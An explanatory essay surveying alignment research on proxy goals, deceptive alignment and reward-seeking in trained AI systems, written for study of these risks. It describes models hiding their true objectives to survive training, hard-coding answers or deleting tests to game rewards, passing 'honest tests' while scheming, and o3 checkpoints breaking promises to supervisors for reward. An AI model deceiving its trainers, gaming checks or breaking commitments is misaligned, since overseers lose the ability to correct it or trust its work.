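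In 2019 Hubinger also described a version of the instrumental case in which the score is the cleanliness of the room and the proxy is the amount of dirt in the dustpan. Hubinger said that cleaning the room causes more dirt to be in the pan. This confused a commenter, who thought that putting dirt in the dustpan makes the room clean, not the other way round. The commenter thought the example fitted a different pattern, in which an agent has to do one thing to do another, comes to value both, and later does only the first because it has become easier.

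Imagining outside interference settles which arrows exist. A person who mops the room cleans it but leaves the pan empty, and a person who pours potting soil into the pan fills it without making the room any cleaner. So neither state causes the other, and strictly speaking they have a common cause, which is the movement of dirt from the floor to the pan. The table above avoids this problem by scoring the removal of dust from the floor, which happens just before the dust reaches the cleaner. Hubinger's arrow makes sense as a description of the robot's options, because in training every plan for filling the pan involves cleaning the floor. The commenter's arrow is riskier to rely on, because it implies that a full pan means a clean room however the pan was filled.

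Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, analyse the same kind of break from the perspective of someone who relies on a measure. Goodhart's law is roughly the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimises for it. In one version, which they call metric manipulation, somebody sets the measure directly and changes nothing else, like a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. The air freshener does the same to the smell of lemon. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model (a network trained to score answers) may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

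*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar graphs to AI systems trained on coding tasks. The central node is a motivation's influence on the system's behaviour once deployed, and the graphs are used to work out which motivations cause themselves to gain influence. Suppose a system seeks a high reward number in the log files. Passing the test cases raises both that number and the reward that the training algorithm uses, so training reinforces the motivation if passing the tests is the system's best option. If the system can edit the log files directly, it can raise the number without raising the real reward. The motivation can therefore do well or badly in training, depending on what the system can do.

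Developers can also set up a common cause on purpose. In an example from the same essay, developers want AI research to advance over many years. They cannot measure that during training, so they grade each piece of work by how much it seems to contribute. A system that came to value the long-term advance would score well because good work raises both the grade and the long-term advance. The system's objective would then be closer than the score to what the developers wanted, so long as their grades are any good.

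### How much foresight each form needs

In 2019, Hubinger called for a demonstration of an agent whose abilities carried over to a new environment but whose objective did not. He predicted that the side-effect form would appear first, because the instrumental form needs a model that can plan further ahead and pursue one thing as a means to another. The sweeping robot can score well without representing cleanliness, whereas the dust-collecting robot has to connect cleaning with the dust it will get. In later experiments, agents rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys. This fits the side-effect form, because picking up a key led to an open chest.

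The foresight an agent needs depends on how far the proxy lies beyond the score. Dust reaches the vacuum cleaner almost at once, so looking one step ahead would be enough. Deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues class as instrumental proxy alignment, requires much more. In their toy example, the training score rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, while its mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can change the agent only after the first or second of the five runs. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of those runs, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three. To choose the second plan, the agent has to know how its training works and when it will end.

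More recent arguments also support the link with foresight. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, motivations further downstream of selection rely more on good decision-making. A system that behaves well only to gain power later might mistake a test for a real opportunity, and training could then remove the motivation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a system that seeks reward itself can score well without extra instrumental reasoning.

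The behavioural selection essay also cites a real system that sometimes behaves in the instrumental way. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model from 2024, schemes on behalf of animal welfare in some related contexts, though it rarely schemes in general. The essay uses "motivation" only to predict inputs and outputs, so the example does not show that the model searches for plans that protect animals.

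Foresight matters differently once the environment changes. To exploit a dustbin that can be opened, the sweeping robot has to scatter dust so that it can sweep more later, even though scattering adds nothing to its count. The dust-collecting robot only has to notice that the soil is a richer source of dust. A short-sighted robot with a side-effect proxy might therefore behave well for a long time in an environment where a better planner with the same objective would not.

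### Imprecise copies and useful mistakes

Proxy alignment is one of three kinds of pseudo-alignment in the 2019 classification. Another is approximate alignment, in which the mesa-objective is an imprecise copy of the score. This can happen because the network has to represent the objective in its weights and may not have room for all the details.

Suppose, as an invented example, that $d$ units of detergent earn a score of $10d - 0.1d^2$, because too much detergent leaves a sticky film. A small network might represent only the first term, $10d$, as its proxy. If the tank holds 5 units in training, using all of it gives 50 on the proxy and 47.5 on the true score, and both are highest when the whole tank is used. With a tank of 100 units, using everything gives 1,000 on the proxy but a true score of 0. The best choice is 50 units, which scores 250. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same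 pattern in statistics, where a simple formula fits well over the observed range, but strong selection then pushes into a region where the neglected terms dominate.

A larger network could represent the second term, but training in this example would not reward learning it, because both formulas lead to the same behaviour with a small tank. The boundary with proxy alignment is also vague, since a sufficiently crude copy of the score is just a proxy for it. The distinction is most useful when the error clearly comes from limited capacity, because developers can increase capacity.

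In suboptimality alignment, a mesa-optimiser behaves well because of a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is completely destroyed, so it cleans and earns a good score. If it corrects this mistake after deployment, it stops cleaning. An aligned robot that made mistakes would instead clean better as it learned more.

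This can happen even if the robot's surroundings stay the same. If the plant pots had stood on the floor throughout training and the dust-collecting robot had never tried them, its good behaviour would have depended on ignorance. It could then have switched to the pots whenever it discovered them.

Hubinger later wrote, in *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, that the 2019 paper may have seriously understated the importance of this case, especially where the model lacks information. He was worried about a model that has not yet worked out that deceiving its developers would better serve its proxy objective. Tests for deception during training would find nothing, because the model would not yet be deceptive. It could still become deceptive after deployment if it came across the missing information, which an adversary might supply.

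A commenter doubted that this would be catastrophic, arguing that a system as capable as a human would surely know about deception already, and a weaker one could not cause human extinction. People would also keep monitoring systems after deployment, so they would probably notice early, clumsy attempts and fix the problem. Hubinger replied that a model might know about deception and still expect it to fail, or might think that it was fully aligned. The commenter agreed and revised the claim to cover any model that had not yet realised deception was a good strategy. Hubinger's reply weakens the argument about capability, since a very capable model could hold either of those beliefs. It affects the argument about monitoring less, but that argument holds only if the first attempts are detectable and harmless enough to recover from.

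## Why training may settle on the proxy

In the two-level formula, a mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy it produces. So two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour throughout training earn the same score:

$$\pi_{\theta_1} = \pi_{\theta_2} \text{ on the training data} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta_1})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta_2})\right]$$

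Hubinger and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability, and they consider it critical because it makes every other source of pseudo-alignment worse. Some training methods also select on a model's internals by penalising large weights, but this penalty is far too coarse to pick out an objective.

A version of the red-door maze shows how many rules can tie for a perfect training score. Suppose the goal object in every training maze is a red door in the top right corner, next to a window, and no other object has any of these four properties. A rule for which objects to approach must give an answer for each of the 16 possible combinations of properties. Training fixes only two of these answers, yes for objects with all four properties and no for objects with none, and leaves the other 14 open. "Approach doors" is therefore one of $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ rules that get a perfect score.

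### The lamp and the button

Training sometimes makes no use of information in the environment that would identify the right objective. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The training score depends only on the lamp. A model that maximises button presses and a model that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so they receive the same rewards at the same moments.

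An engineer could tell from the log which objective was correct, because the reward arrives ten seconds after the press and so must come from the lamp. But the timing is the same for both models, so selection by score cannot use it to favour the model that values lamplight.

Developers could change this by adding a second switch that works when the button is broken, since the two models would then behave differently. They could also train part of the model to predict the reward. If it predicted the reward at the moment of the press, it would be off by ten seconds, and training would correct the error even though it didn't affect how the model pressed the button.

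### What makes a proxy easier to learn

When a proxy and the training objective lead to equal scores, other influences on training determine which one the model learns to pursue. A model that pursues a proxy can also score higher than one that pursues the training objective itself, because it has less to compute. If training has already built in the knowledge that some quantity leads to a high score, the model doesn't have to work this out each time it acts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realise that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than reacting to pain.

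A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose each plan's true score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the best of $n$ plans scores $n/(n+1)$ on average. A model with the true objective has to trace each plan's consequences all the way to the score, so it has time to compare only 4 plans and averages 0.8. A model with a proxy can compare 19. The proxy ranks plans correctly in 90% of situations, where the chosen plan averages 0.95, and is useless in the rest, where the chosen plan averages 0.5. The model with the proxy therefore averages 0.905 overall.

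| Computation available | True objective | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 plans or 19 plans | 0.800 | 0.905 |
| 40 plans or 190 plans | 0.976 | 0.945 |

The proxy scores higher when computation is limited, even though it fails in a tenth of the training situations, but the true objective scores higher with ten times as much computation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that similarly found that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy reward.

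This is why Hubinger and colleagues call a speed penalty a "double-edged sword". It discourages search, but if the model searches anyway, the penalty acts like a cut in its computation and moves it from the lower row of the table towards the upper one. Complex environments may have a similar effect, because they offer more proxies and make it slower to work out what leads to the score.

A proxy can also have a shorter description than the true objective. Pseudo-aligned objectives far outnumber robustly aligned ones, so some are probably simpler than any robustly aligned objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect the difference to be largest where the model's inputs contain little information about the true objective. Early humans could not observe DNA, so valuing genetic fitness would have required an inborn model of it, whereas they could sense food and pain directly. This argument seems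 weaker for a language model, whose training text describes at length what people want. Simplicity can even favour a broader and better goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of "follow instructions", which may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English". InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on instructions in English, also followed them in French.

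Langosco and colleagues add that proxies can be denser than the intended objective, meaning that an agent encounters them more often. For example, people eat far more often than they have children. Training does not reward the proxy itself, so a denser proxy brings no extra reward. Density matters more for a model that learns or plans by its own objective as it runs, because frequent feedback lets the model find out sooner whether a plan is working.

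The last of these pressures comes from the order in which a network's parts develop. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter given the current values of the others, so a component that only helps in combination with others tends to appear after them. A cleaning robot must predict which movements sweep the floor in order to pursue sweeping. It must also predict when sweeping leaves the floor clean in order to pursue cleanliness, but that prediction is no use until the robot can sweep. Hubinger and colleagues infer that a mesa-optimiser would first become competent at pursuing proxies, and might become more robustly aligned later. They call the argument informal, and it doesn't guarantee that the later stage will happen. If sweeping always cleans the floor in training, the extra prediction never raises the score.

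Training on more varied tasks would break many accidental correlations, such as the one between redness and doors, but others may hold across nearly all tasks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests that acquiring resources is useful in so many real-world tasks that training could consistently reinforce it as a goal. The reward signal itself correlates with reward in every task, so a model could also learn to seek reward.

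### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions for goal misgeneralisation, which they too define by behaviour. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust abilities, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it in the new environment.

Without enough diversity in training, agents tend to memorise action sequences that fail when the environment changes, so they show no competence there. The proxy is necessary because the agent earned a high reward in training, so the objective its behaviour appears to serve must have correlated with the intended one there. The correlation need not be perfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy that pursues the proxy is still close to optimal on average if situations where the two objectives differ are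 rare enough.

An agent could meet both conditions and still learn the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues also consider the conditions weak, since almost every real-world problem needs diverse training and complex environments contain many proxies. In their view, the outcome therefore depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm.

### The counting argument

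Some writers have tried to reach a conclusion without knowing those biases, by counting. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Training selects models by how they behave in training.
2. Many different objectives would produce high-scoring behaviour there.
3. Only a few of them agree with the intended objective elsewhere.
4. Training has no particular tendency to find those few.
5. So a mesa-optimiser with a high score probably has a wrong objective.

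Hubinger and colleagues write that most high-scoring mesa-optimisers will be pseudo-aligned, which is close to the third premise. The fourth premise turns this claim about how common pseudo-aligned mesa-optimisers are among high scorers into one about what training will probably produce. In the four-property maze, treating all the rules as equally likely gives "approach doors" a chance of 1 in 16,384.

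A stronger form of the argument concerns deceptive alignment, often called scheming. Almost any long-term goal could give a capable model a reason to score well in training, so very many goals are compatible with a high score. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against the version in a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith.

A parallel counting argument, about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, reaches a false conclusion. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible input-output tables has about 430 million digits. Nearly all the tables that get the 992 examples right are wrong on nearly all other pairs. The argument therefore implies that the network will fail on new sums, yet such networks do generalise.

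Networks can represent the bad solutions, so a limit on what they can represent is not the explanation either. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on other data. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many had weights close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples. So training must strongly favour some solutions over others, and the fourth premise cannot be a safe default.

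Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how the outcomes are divided up. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, a random point along a radius gives 1/2, and a random midpoint gives 1/4. A count of goals likewise depends on how the space of goals is described.

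Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. A hospital system might use a language model to propose operation plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. This system contains a search with an explicit objective, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose. With enough proposals, it might pick a plan that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating. They conclude that knowing a system's inner objective may reveal little about what it will do. This is a fair warning against treating a mesa-objective as a complete description of a model, but proxies remain a problem, because a hospital that never operates fails its patients whether or not an inner objective is the best way to describe its system.

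### Counting with the right weights

Several commenters on the essay replied that Belrose and Pope had refuted the wrong counting argument. Belrose and Pope's parallel argument counts functions, whereas training selects parameter settings, and a simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalise. Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value.

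Another commenter asked how much the number of surviving rules matters once rules are weighted by simplicity. In the four-property maze, it matters very little. Four of the 16,384 surviving rules use only one property: approach doors, red things, things in the corner or things by a window. A network with a strong bias towards short rules would probably learn one of these. Adding a training maze whose door is blue, far from the corner and away from any window would only halve the number of surviving rules, to 8,192. But it would eliminate three of the four short ones, leaving "approach doors".

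The same example shows a limit of the evidence about addition. The network there generalised to new sums of the same kind as its training sums. An agent that approaches red things would also do perfectly in new mazes of the same kind as its training mazes, because every door in them is red. Such generalisation shows that training favours regular rules over irregular ones, and "approach red things" is a regular rule. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that training performance predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different, which helps their case. But such a test set can distinguish the proxy from the goal only if the two would lead to different behaviour on it.

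Byrnes conceded that counting arguments give negligible evidence for catastrophe if schemers are ruled out for other reasons. This matters for proxies in particular. Only a model that understands its training can pursue almost any goal and still score well. A simple agent's goal has to lead to good behaviour by itself, and a few well-chosen training situations may eliminate most alternative goals.

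In a similar exchange about the 2026 essay, a commenter proposed counting all possible weight settings of an enormous network, and guessed that only a vanishingly small fraction of the superintelligent ones would be friendly. The essay's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers actually train systems.

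Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Supporting an estimate that low takes positive evidence about inductive biases, as well as the failure of the counting argument. They offer some evidence, such as a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but only briefly. For ordinary proxies, the counting argument does show that a good score is weak evidence of the right objective, because many other objectives could produce the same score. Measurements are still needed to establish whether training favours the wrong one.

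### Measuring the biases

The bias of neural networks towards simple functions depends partly on their design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) alters this bias by learning new activation functions, the formulas that each unit applies to its input. The standard activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and seems to be critical to the bias. The paper identifies tasks for which the bias of ReLU networks is suboptimal, and the areas it examines include shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy feature that happens to predict the answer. The supervised version of the red-door problem is therefore partly due to design choices that developers could change.

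In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured which objectives agents appear to learn when the reward is consistent with more than one. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. In the basic set-up there was no other object, so "reach crosses" and "reach red things" earned the same reward. Twelve agents trained on one goal and 96 trained on two in succession, with 3 million steps per goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

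The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, based on some of the pairs, and these scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

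This ordering does not hold for all neural networks. Langosco and colleagues used the same training algorithm in a different maze to train an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

To explain their results, Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level $L$, and each feature's share depends on how strongly the network responds to it. If all values start at zero and training runs to convergence, an object with features $\phi'$ ends up with the value

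$$v(\phi') = L \, \frac{\phi' \cdot K\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot K\phi_g}$$

where $\phi_g$ lists the features of the goal and $K$ is a table of feature strengths and similarities that the researchers fitted to the agents' choices. The fitted strength is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, which explains why a red diamond teaches an agent more about red than a red cross does.

A second stage of training starts from the values reached at the end of the first. The table shows the model's results for two training histories that end with the same goal, with values as a percentage of $L$.

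| Training history | Value of "cross" | Value of "red" | Value of "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 67% | 33% | −5% |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 93% | 7% | 33% |

In the second history, the agent already values crosses when it first meets a red one, so training has less to add and red gains little value. The second stage also doesn't teach the agent to stop valuing blue. On this simplified calculation, the agent would still value blue more than red, even though it trained on red crosses last.

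Brown and Young observed both effects in the real agents. The agents kept values from the first stage after the second, including values for features that the second goal lacked, and a feature shared by both goals inhibited learning of new features. A version of their model that used only the last stage fitted much worse, with an error of 0.204 against 0.151 for the full model. The exact order mattered less, since ignoring it raised the error only to 0.153. They used one network design and one random seed per agent, and their evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show whether the agents search.

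### Sticky goals

If a proxy develops early, later training might replace it or build on it. Hubinger (2022), in *Sticky goals*, asks which of these happens once a model understands what its training rewards. Gradient descent could change the model's goal to the training objective. Or it could leave the old proxy in place as a long-term goal, with a high training score as a means to it, which would be deceptive alignment. He considered it quite unclear which was more likely, and proposed an experiment in the video game Minecraft:

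1. Train an agent to build houses out of diamonds in one particular area of the map.
2. Lock it out of that area and train it to collect as many diamonds as possible.
3. Let it do whatever it likes, without reward, and see whether it builds diamond houses. Then repeat the last two steps.

If the agent returns to building houses, training may have kept the original goal and made diamonds a means to it. If it only collects diamonds, training has probably replaced the goal. A version of the experiment for language models would train a model to imitate users of the forum 4chan, then train it until a classifier could not tell its comments from those on Reddit's politics forum. This would test whether the model had learned to imitate an ordinary Reddit user or a 4chan user posting on Reddit.

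One commenter offered to bet 10 to 1 against stickiness and predicted that the agent would not build houses more than 90% of the time. Another pointed out that a negative result would mean little unless something else, such as a skill, had survived the second stage. Someone also doubted whether a house-building agent would be good enough at reasoning from means to ends for the hypothesis to apply. Hubinger basically agreed with these comments but thought such experiments were worth running anyway.

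Hubinger also expected training to eventually favour deceptive models as training objectives become more complex. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal should be about equally hard whatever the objective, while building the objective into the weights gets harder as it becomes more complex. A commenter objected that a deceptive model also needs information about the training objective. Hubinger answered that the model could infer the objective at run time, without storing it as a goal. The commenter replied that an aligned model could do the same and adopt the inferred objective as its goal, so complexity need not favour deception. After talking with Hubinger, the commenter accepted his position for one special case, in which only a bias towards simplicity matters and the model works out nearly everything at run time.

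Nobody appears to have published results from either version of the experiment. Brown and Young's work on two-stage agents comes closest, and it shows that early preferences can survive further training. But reaching a red cross did not help their agents reach a blue one, so the results cannot show whether training would turn an old goal into a motive for pursuing the new one.

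## Whether training instils a proxy, the score itself or a mixture of motives

Red doors and diamonds are things in an agent's environment, but a language model that can tell it is in training could also pursue something about the training itself, such as the reward. Researchers disagree about what large amounts of reinforcement learning would teach such a model to pursue. The 2019 account by Hubinger and colleagues suggests it would pursue a proxy, at least early on. Ajeya Cotra (2022) and Joe Carlsmith (2023) discussed models that come to care about reward itself. A model might also care about something unrelated to its training and treat a good score as a means to it, as in deceptive alignment. Alex Turner expects it to learn many habits, each tied to a context, which need not add up to a single objective.

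In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner describes reward as something that shapes the computations in a network. Suppose a robot sees some rubbish, picks it up and receives a reward. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the action, even if the robot has no concept of reward. That computation might amount to "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, grab it". So the fact that reward shaped a model is a poor reason to assume that the model seeks reward. But the argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking. If a model already thinks about its reward when deciding what to do, and its decisions score well, the same kind of update strengthens that way of thinking.

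### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model covers all of these possibilities. They published it in December 2025, in the essay whose causal graphs appeared earlier. The model's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions. Turner's rubbish-grabbing rule is one example. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome $X$, and they call such a pattern an $X$-seeker. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that this vocabulary could improve alignment research because it may correspond better to what happens in training.

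A pattern's influence is the extent to which the model's actions depend on it. One way to measure this is to remove the pattern, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and see how much the probabilities of the model's actions change in a context $c$:

$$\text{influence}(c) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{without pattern}}(\cdot \mid c) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

The right-hand side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if removing the pattern doesn't change the probabilities, and grows the more the two sets differ. Mallen and Shlegeris offer the formula only as an illustration, because zeroing some weights may not remove anything meaningful.

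Reinforcement learning then selects patterns as follows:

1. The patterns active in an episode push the model towards certain actions.
2. The actions have consequences, and the training software computes a reward from some of them.
3. The update increases the influence of the patterns that pushed for well-rewarded actions.
4. Over many episodes, the patterns whose actions do most to increase their own influence tend to shape how the model behaves after deployment.

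The essay's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Simplified, its causal graph is a chain:

code → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

A model can aim at any point on this chain. Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment or at something that closely causes it, such as reward. Schemers aim at something further along, such as long-term power, and need influence to get it. The remaining possibility is a kludge, a mixture of motives such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, each of which may operate only in some contexts. The proxy-seekers of earlier sections and Turner's habits both belong in this last category. A competent model of any of these kinds can earn the maximum reward.

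An example with invented numbers shows how a proxy-seeker and a reward-seeker can earn the same score. Each task has ten tests, and the reward model adds 4 points for a finished program. The proxy-seeker's goal is to pass tests, the reward-seeker's is to score highly, and a third model's is to do what the user wants.

| Situation | Test-seeker | Reward-seeker | User-serving model |
|---|---|---|---|
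| All ten tests are correct | Writes the program: 14 | Writes the program: 14 | Writes the program: 14 |
| One test demands a wrong answer | Hard-codes that answer: 14 | Hard-codes that answer: 14 | Leaves that test failing: 13 |
| Developers offer 20 points for deleting the tests | Writes the program: 14 | Deletes the tests: 20 | Writes the program: 14 |

Only the situations in the top two rows occur in training. The test-seeker and the reward-seeker score the same in both, so selection does not favour one over the other. It does disfavour the user-serving model, which loses a point whenever a test is wrong. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise argue that under any flawed reward, the motives developers intend do not score highest.

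The bottom row is an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that seeks influence in deployment declines because it wants to avoid that training, and so would a competent schemer. An honest test can expose a reward-seeker, but a refusal is compatible with nearly every other motive, including the intended one. If developers use these tests to choose which models to release, they select against reward-seekers and possibly in favour of schemers good enough to pass.

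The motives also lead to different behaviour when nobody is grading. The test-seeker would presumably keep making tests pass. The reward-seeker's goal is no longer well defined, though Mallen and Shlegeris think it might act as if it could still be in training. A schemer would seek lasting power. A mixture's behaviour is the hardest to predict, because it depends on which of its motives the new situation triggers.

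### What could break the tie

Because several motives can earn the maximum reward, predicting which ones training instils also requires what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning every influence on a model's motives other than selection by behaviour. They compare selection to the evidence in Bayesian inference and these other influences to the prior. Pressure for speed favours context-bound habits over reward-seeking, and reward-seeking over scheming, since a schemer has to work out why a good score serves its goal. Simplicity may favour a single general motive over a long list of special ones, and the counting argument, if sound, favours schemers. A schemer might also become a reward-seeker, because the mechanisms for doing anything else may degrade if it only ever seeks reward in training.

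Training can only reinforce what a model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning some reward hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this to motives, arguing that exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates at all. A model can pass a test in order to help or in order to score points, and the result is the same, so it may matter a great deal which kind of reasoning occurs first.

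Training on more varied tasks can also favour reward-seeking. A model with a mixture of motives has none suited to a new kind of task, whereas a reward-seeker can reason about what the grader is likely to reward. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can be very unlikely at the start and still dominate by the end if the training tasks are diverse enough. When initial probability and task diversity are plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary of the region where it dominates is roughly a straight line.

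A simpler calculation shows how a line like this can arise. Suppose that training covers $K$ environments. Reasoning about reward starts with a small probability $p_0$ in all of them, while a habit specific to each environment starts with probability $q_0$. Either would raise the reward by $A$. Under basic gradient ascent on expected reward, a rare behaviour spreads at a rate proportional to the square of its probability. All $K$ environments strengthen the same reasoning, but only one strengthens each habit:

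$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx K A p^2, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} \approx A q^2$$

The reasoning takes off at about $t = 1/(K A p_0)$ and the habits at about $t = 1/(A q_0)$, so the reasoning takes off first if $K p_0 > q_0$. If habits start at 1% and reasoning about reward at 0.01%, $K$ must be more than 100 environments. Making the reasoning ten times rarer raises that threshold to 1,000, which gives the straight line. But the calculation assumes that reasoning reinforced in one environment becomes equally likely in all the others. Without any transfer, $K$ drops out of the comparison and the habits take off first.

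The usual arguments for expecting reward-seekers are that their goal is simple and that they need no extra instrumental reasoning. Redwood Research points out that these arguments apply equally to other fitness-seekers. They therefore also give reason to expect models that seek, for example, influence in deployment, and such models would behave differently from reward-seekers in an honest test.

### Reflection and other omissions

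In a later clarification, Mallen stressed that the motives in the model can all produce the same behaviour in training, assuming there is a single best way to behave. The reason to tell them apart is to predict behaviour after training. For example, people often see a model cheat on coding tasks without asking why. A more capable model that coherently wanted reward would have reason to find creative new ways of getting it. A model that cheats because of motives tuned to its training tasks is less likely to pursue strategies unlike any it met in training.

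Oliver Habryka, commenting on the original essay, objected that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. Mallen agreed, and wrote that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause. This gap is serious because an AI system could examine its own habits, decide that some of them conflict, and settle on a goal that no training episode had selected. The selection model has no step for this.

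Mallen also expects motives to keep changing after deployment, as human motives have changed through culture, particularly once AI systems have better memory and communicate more with one another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls fitness-seeking motives unstable for similar reasons. For instance, they might start out unambitious and develop into coordinated, long-term misalignment through shared context. If motives do change in this way, even a perfect measurement of them at the end of training could go out of date.

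### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

Experiments with small agents provide little evidence about reward-seeking. Brown and Young's mazes, for instance, contained nothing that could have taught an agent what a grader was. Language models may know a good deal about how developers train them, but their cheating alone doesn't reveal a motive. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models often learned, without instruction, to exploit loopholes in four training games, including a flawed proxy metric and a chance to tamper with the reward. Both a reward-seeker and a kludge could behave this way. For example, a model could have learned to skip difficult tests without ever thinking about reward.

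*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for the motive more directly by changing what models believe about their graders. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. They studied checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OpenAI's o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

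The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described a grader's preference as fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested. None of the documents were meant to show AI systems acting on the preference, because a model could simply have copied that behaviour.

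They made two copies of each checkpoint. One copy learned that the grader rewards some feature and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $r_1$ of the first copy's outputs and a share $r_2$ of the second's, the measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log odds:

$$\text{grader gap} = \ln \frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln \frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

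A positive gap means the model's behaviour agrees with the grader. Measuring the gap in log odds keeps it meaningful when a feature is already very common or very rare.

The method needed documents that set two authorities in conflict. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law prefers a certain coding style and adopted it. Its reasoning was that the leadership must endorse EU law. With two authorities in conflict, the method correctly identified whom each of three such models served on a set of short Python tasks.

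For o3, the researchers began with neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour trended upwards from early to late checkpoints, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, whereas a general increase in obedience would have affected those too.

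The next experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

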